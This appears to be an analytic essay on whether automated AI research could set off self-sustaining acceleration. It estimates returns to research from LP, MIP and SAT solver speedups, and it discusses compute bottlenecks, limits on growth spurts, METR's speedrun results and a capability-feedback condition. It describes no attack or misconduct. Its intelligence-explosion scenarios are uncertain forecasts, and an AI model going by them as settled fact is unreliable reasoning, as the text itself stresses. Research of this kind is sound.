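The ninefold LP speedup is 3.17 doublings. Since the simple ratio is 1.51, the number of authors must have doubled about 2.1 times over the same 20 years. The table applies that growth rate to other LP speedups. The table is only an illustration, because the number of authors may have grown at a different rate before 1998.

| LP speedup | Period | r by simple division |
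|---|---|---|
| 43,500 (planning model) | 1988–2003 | 9.8 |
| 3,300 (average) | 1988–2004 | 7.0 |
| 3,300, then no further gain | 1988–2015 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 20 years | 1.5 |
| none | 2004–2015 | 0 |

The model treats r as a constant, but for LP it ranges from 0 to almost 10, depending on the period and the LP models tested. Erdil's team got a value near 1 mainly because their test began when the fastest progress was nearly over. With the same growth in the number of authors, a 50-fold MIP speedup over 20 years would give an r of about 2.7.

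A much smaller correction could move the LP ratio, r, below the threshold of 1. The number of authors doubled 2.1 times, so a 4.3-fold speedup would make r equal to 1. If having more solvers to choose from accounted for half of the ninefold gain, the remaining speedup would be 4.5-fold and r would be about 1.

The measure of research input is at least as uncertain as the speedup. Many people who publish on LP probably never work on a commercial solver, and the teams that do may have grown at a quite different rate. Solver developers also use a lot of computing to test their ideas. If computing made up half of their research input and grew 20-fold, in line with hardware speed, total input would have doubled about 3.2 times instead of 2.1, and r would again be about 1.

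### Whether AI researchers would run short of computing

In the derivation above, research grows in step with the number of AI copies. But if those copies need computing for experiments, a fixed stock of hardware could hold them back. Suppose that research input is

I = Nˢ E^(1−s),

where N is the number of researchers, E is the computing available for experiments and s is between 0 and 1. If E is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 2ˢ, so progress accelerates only if s × r exceeds 1. With s at one half, r must be above 2. The SAT estimate of 3.54 meets that condition, but the LP and chess estimates do not.

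If researchers and experiments have to grow in fixed proportions, extra researchers add nothing once experiments run short, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

Experiments take up most of the computing that AI developers use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments. That split does not show how much progress would slow if developers had many more researchers but ran fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

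Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs. If an experiment needs half as much computing, the same hardware can run twice as many, and the original condition that r exceeds 1 applies again. Solver developers get the same benefit, since a faster solver finishes its tests sooner. But they also add harder models to their tests as solvers improve. AI researchers may likewise need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models, in which case more efficient algorithms would not let them run many more.

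Algorithms that help only in very large training runs create a further bottleneck. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but considers the evidence shaky. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that developers may have found such algorithms because they were rapidly increasing their computing power. If that power were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. In a partial parallel, solver developers adopted PDHG for LP once GPUs made it competitive.

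Hardware is also unlikely to stay fixed if AI earns money. Erdil and his co-authors describe an economy that reinvests its output in machines, which then contribute to research. In that economy, growth accelerates if r + α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output depends on the stock of machines. If α is 0.3, r must exceed 0.7, and even the chess estimate does. This route would be slower because someone has to earn the money and build the machines.

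### Stalls, backlogs and easy gains

The standstill in LP shows that high returns can disappear even while people keep working on a problem. An AI system might similarly speed up its own development for a few months and then stop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts" and describes two ways they could end. One is that AI cannot improve some part of the process. If half of the computing in a training run goes to such a part, making the other half 100 times more efficient reduces the total by a factor of less than two. Crossover limits the barrier method in the same way. Growth spurts could also end at a natural ceiling, since code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

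The solver record gives some support to optimistic AI forecasts. MIP solvers kept improving after 2004 while LP solvers stood still, and LP solvers later gained from new methods. AI developers can also work on several things, including training data, network design and how models use computing power when they answer. That helps only if progress in one area can make up for a lack of progress in the others.

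The 1998 MIP release drew on a backlog of old ideas, so comparing its speedup with the number of researchers in the 1990s would overstate the returns to their work. Removing the release's tenfold gain from the chained speedup of 29,530 leaves about 2,950 and lowers r by 22%. The backlog doesn't affect the LP estimate, which uses later data and a different kind of problem.

The same episode also suggests that extra labour can be very productive when good ideas are waiting for someone to implement them. If AI research has a similar backlog, automated researchers could work through it quickly. Their progress would slow once they had used it up, unless they could produce new ideas of similar value.

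*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit. Evidence for this comes from METR, an AI evaluation organization that studied the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

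METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. They started from code that people had already optimized heavily, so few easy gains may have been left, and the published curve comes from a single run. The result is still a reason to doubt that ten times as many AI researchers would make ten times as much progress.

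### Applying the argument to current AI

A faster LP solver does not write better LP solvers. Solver data can therefore help show how research improves software, but not how better AI increases research. An AI forecast needs both, and Cunningham and his co-authors combine them in one condition. Progress accelerates without extra people or hardware if

(return to research) × (extra research per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

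The return to research is the same quantity as r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points. One point must therefore increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

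For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. On these numbers, the feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

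That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research:

| Return to research | Basis | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | chess | 19% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.08 | LP solvers | 14% |
| 2.1 | AI efficiency growing 10× a year instead of 3× | 7% |
| 3.54 | SAT solvers | 4% |

The LP estimate barely changes the result, but the SAT estimate would reverse it. Epoch AI's best guess that AI efficiency grows tenfold a year would also reverse it, because the 9% gain would then be more than enough.

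But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and his co-authors consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point. Labour is only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity. The return may also have fallen, because research inputs have recently grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

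However, the gain per point seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. In a note on the work, METR (2026) describes the calculation as a loose first draft, finds none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

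Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize. AI companies could test some of these assumptions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The company could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
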